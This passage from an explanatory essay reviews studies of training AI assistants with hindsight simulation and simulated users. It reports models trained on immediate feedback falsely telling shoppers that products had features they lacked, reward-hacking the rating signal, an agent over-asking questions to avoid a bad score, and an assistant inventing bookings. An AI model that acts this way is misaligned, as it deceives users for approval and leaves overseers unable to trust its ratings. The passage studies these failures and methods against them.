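and adjusts the assistant to raise 1/(1 + e^−m), the probability it implies for the customer's actual choice. This starts at 50%. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other, m is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or 0.14, and the implied probability is 53%.

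### Satisfied customers with the wrong product

Under immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction rose throughout training while their utility fell, but with hindsight feedback both rose. The table shows the final results for Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
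| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Since no purchase scores below −1, an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of these customers bought something that failed their requirement. On average, they would have done better to leave without buying anything. PPO did more damage than DPO, probably because an assistant that keeps writing new answers can find more ways to get high scores from the reward model. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Llama 3 8B to recommend restaurants and online courses.

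Two hundred people then played the customer. The researchers assigned half of them to a Llama 3 model trained with DPO on immediate feedback and half to one trained with hindsight. Participants could ask about the feature they needed or the price, received answers the model had written in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5, then rated it again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

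| | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The difference between the immediate ratings has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a company that relied on those ratings couldn't have told the two models apart. Immediate ratings were significantly correlated with utility for the model trained with hindsight but not for the other model.

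Participants weren't spending their own money, and they learned the outcome within minutes. Liang and colleagues call the first method RLHF, but a language model supplied the feedback for both methods. To check that the model was a fair substitute for human judges, they had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The model's preference matched the majority's in all ten, but with so few scenarios, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 70%.

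### What else changed in the models

Training on shopping alone also changed the models' scores on other tests. On HaluEval, where a model has to recognize made-up answers, Llama 3 8B was right about 57% of question-answering examples before training, 50% after immediate feedback (about what guessing would score) and 58% after hindsight training. When researchers asked for private email addresses, the original model refused 62% of the time, the model trained on immediate feedback 58% and the one trained with hindsight 71%. Immediate feedback thus made the model somewhat worse at tasks other than shopping. Hindsight training improved on the original model slightly on some tests, including HaluEval, and more on others.

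*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at the effects of training on immediate feedback by controlling the information the assistant had about the feature a customer wanted. When the product lacked the feature, Llama 3 falsely claimed that it was there 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterward. When the assistant had no information about the feature, claims that the product had it rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. These beliefs changed much less than its claims, so the main problem was that its claims no longer reflected its beliefs.

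An earlier paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, argued that ordinary training can unintentionally teach models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in that paper's code. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the paper's claims. Their criticism doesn't concern the shopping experiments, which used a different setup.

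### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues published their work on hindsight simulation in a conference volume in July 2026, but the assistants they trained are small models from 2023 and 2024. The sycophantic GPT-4o update suggests that larger models have the same problem, but the experiments don't show that hindsight simulation fixes it in those models. Liang and colleagues expect the method to work better as models improve, because more capable models should simulate outcomes more accurately.

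A more serious concern is that an assistant and its simulator may share errors. If both wrongly treat a home remedy as effective, the assistant will recommend it and the simulated patient will recover. Liang and colleagues reply that the simulator's errors don't depend on the assistant's answer, so the assistant gains nothing by distorting it. They also tested the concern by using Llama 2 7B as the simulator for its own training. With PPO, utility reached 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback.

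That reply is only partly right. The assistant can't change what the simulator predicts about a purchase, but it can change which purchase people make. In the example with one television, suppose the simulator predicts a 60% chance of an 8K screen instead of 40%. The simulated value of the purchase is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is better than buying nothing. Training would reward anything that persuades the customer to buy, including the false claim. In general, training on simulated outcomes steers people toward whatever the simulator overrates.

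The shopping task limits this danger because a table lists the right answers. Even there, the customer usually learns only about the product they bought, which Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight. In their example with three dishwashers, a customer needed adjustable racks, which the $950 and $770 models had. The assistant trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it. The purchase met the requirement, so the customer had no reason to complain, but its utility was 770/950, or 0.81. Satisfaction and utility matched more closely when the simulator revealed the features of every product, but nobody has a table of right answers for the job that someone turned down.

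### Outcomes that take longer

Whether a television is 8K is clear as soon as the customer turns it on. For longer outcomes, Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error from stopping the simulation early. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, stopping after N steps changes the estimated difference in value between two choices by at most

γ^(N+1) × R/(1 − γ),

where R is the difference between the best and worst possible reward in one step. With γ at 0.9 and R at 1, the total value can vary by 10. A rating with no hindsight could be off by 9, and one given after 30 simulated steps by only about 0.4.

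However, the formula assumes that the simulated steps are accurate. If a simulator gets each step right 95% of the time and later steps build on earlier ones, a 30-step simulation is right throughout only 21% of the time. A longer simulation includes more of the consequences but is less reliable. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a language model may not be enough for complex, multi-stage outcomes, and suggest simulations that adapt as the situation develops. They also note that the same outcome can be good for one person and bad for another, so a simulator may need information about the person it is simulating.

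### Rewarding a whole conversation

Other researchers simulate the rest of the conversation instead of what happens after it. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward each reply according to how the conversation is likely to end. They have GPT-4o-mini play the user, continue the conversation several times from that reply and average

task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's score.

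The task score measures the final result, for example by testing the finished program. The second term penalizes long conversations, and a language model rates how engaging the assistant was.

Suppose a request for a program is ambiguous. If the assistant answers immediately, it uses 500 tokens and gives the user what they wanted 40% of the time. If it asks a question first, it uses 700 tokens in total and succeeds 90% of the time. With λ at 0.0002, and ignoring the judge's score, the reward is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.30 for answering immediately and 0.9 − 0.14 = 0.76 for asking first. A reward based only on the first reply would give a 100-token question −0.02.

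When Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way, it solved 16.5% of a set of difficult math problems with simulated users, compared with 12.5% for the same model instructed to ask questions. For document editing, simulating up to three turns ahead worked better than rewarding each reply on its own. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut their time by 10.4% compared with the original model.

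The trained model sometimes asked too many questions, as Cursor's coding agent did when asking them protected it from a bad score. On a separate test, it asked a question in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. Some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes a simpler reward, the average of the ratings given to each turn by either a separate judge or the simulated user. This average covers the whole conversation, but each turn is rated as it happens, whereas the *CollabLLM* reward includes the finished work.

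### Simulated users are too easy to please

These methods depend on how closely simulated users resemble real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks, and gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users. The AI agent serving them completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. When GPT-4o simulated the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages. Simulated users also gave more information at the start and complained less when something went wrong.

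Their ratings were too generous as well. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher overall than people did, by 18% of the scale, although it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. The human participants were also playing roles, so customers whose flights had really been canceled might differ even more from the model.

Outside customer service, *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between real users and 24 simulated users in coding and writing. *TellOnce* (2026) compared simulated users with records of five AI researchers correcting a coding agent. At the points where a researcher had made a correction, the simulated user expressed the same underlying preference about two-thirds of the time. Cursor trains on real sessions partly because the person using the code editor is hard to simulate.

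In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of simulated user matters for training. They trained copies of a small assistant that differed only in the simulated user they trained with. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same language model after training on messages that real people had sent to OpenAI's models. Two judge models that were given the user's goal scored each completed conversation as a whole.

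With the role-playing user, the assistant's average score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But in a study of 283 people who wrote blog posts and other texts with two assistants side by side, participants preferred its answers to the original assistant's only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic user to the original 58.1% of the time, with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

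Using a larger model helped for the realistic user but made no significant difference for the role-playing user. On a benchmark of real requests, the assistant trained with the larger realistic user beat the original 75% of the time, up from 68% with the smaller one. For math and coding, the choice of simulated user made no significant difference.

Training on real messages doesn't always produce a better simulated user, however. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) introduced UserLM, which also learned from real people's side of conversations with assistants. In the customer-service tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave it 62 out of 100 for resemblance to people, compared with 76 for the best general model. They suspect specialized models like UserLM have trouble following the detailed instructions for these tasks. So a simulated user that works well in open conversation may not work well when it has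 to play a customer with a booking number and a list of conditions.

The study by Suh and colleagues is the strongest evidence here that training with simulated users can help real ones. But its participants chose between answers as they received them, so the study doesn't show that the assistant's advice had better consequences.

### Thanks for a failed task

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) shows why a simulated user's knowledge matters. In 127 runs of up to a year, Kongsilp had small models work on 30 tasks a day and trained them each night on the attempts that seemed to have succeeded. In many of the runs, a separate model read the simulated user's reaction to judge whether an attempt had succeeded.

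In a simulated shop, users knew how good their purchases were, but they were often polite about bad ones. One version of the model that read users' reactions counted this politeness as approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night of training. The next version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the runs trained on the true outcomes, but their performance had declined by day 60, probably because they got too few examples.

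In customer-service tasks, the simulated customer saw only the conversation, not the company's database. The model read customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it chose for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The travel assistant in the experiment by Williams and colleagues invented bookings under similar conditions. A hindsight simulator would simulate the travelers' arrival at the airport before asking them for a rating, so they would know whether their bookings were real.

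### Checking a simulator against real records

Researchers can test simulated outcomes in education because schools and websites record what students get right and wrong. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) trained a tutor partly on whether a simulated student would probably answer correctly after the tutor's reply, but left testing with real students for later.

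In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built simulators of 60 individual people learning chess, English or math. For each subject, they trained a model on many learners, then adapted it to each person's records. They tested each simulator on records held out of training. The chess simulators predicted a player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 instructed to imitate that player. They then used a simulator as the reward for training a chess tutor. Experts rated this tutor as more accurate and more personal than one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student.

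There is weaker evidence that the simulator responds to teaching as real students do. The chess simulator switched to the right move after an explanation 91% of the time, which Yang and colleagues count in its favor. But a simulated student could score 100% by understanding every explanation, which real students don't do. The experts also judged only the tutor's explanations, not whether anyone played better afterward.

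A company could test simulated consequences of advice with the follow-up surveys it already sends. Suppose 950 people followed an assistant's suggestion to talk to their boss and 50 followed its suggestion to resign. The simulator predicts that 60% of the first group and 70% of the second will be glad they did. Three weeks later, the actual shares are 60% and 40%. The simulator looks accurate overall, because it predicted 60.5% and the true figure is 59%. But an assistant trained on its predictions would start telling more people to resign. If everyone resigned and the same rates held, the simulated success rate would rise to 70% while the real one fell to 40%. The company therefore needs to check the predictions separately for each kind of advice, and to survey people again after training has changed what the assistant recommends.
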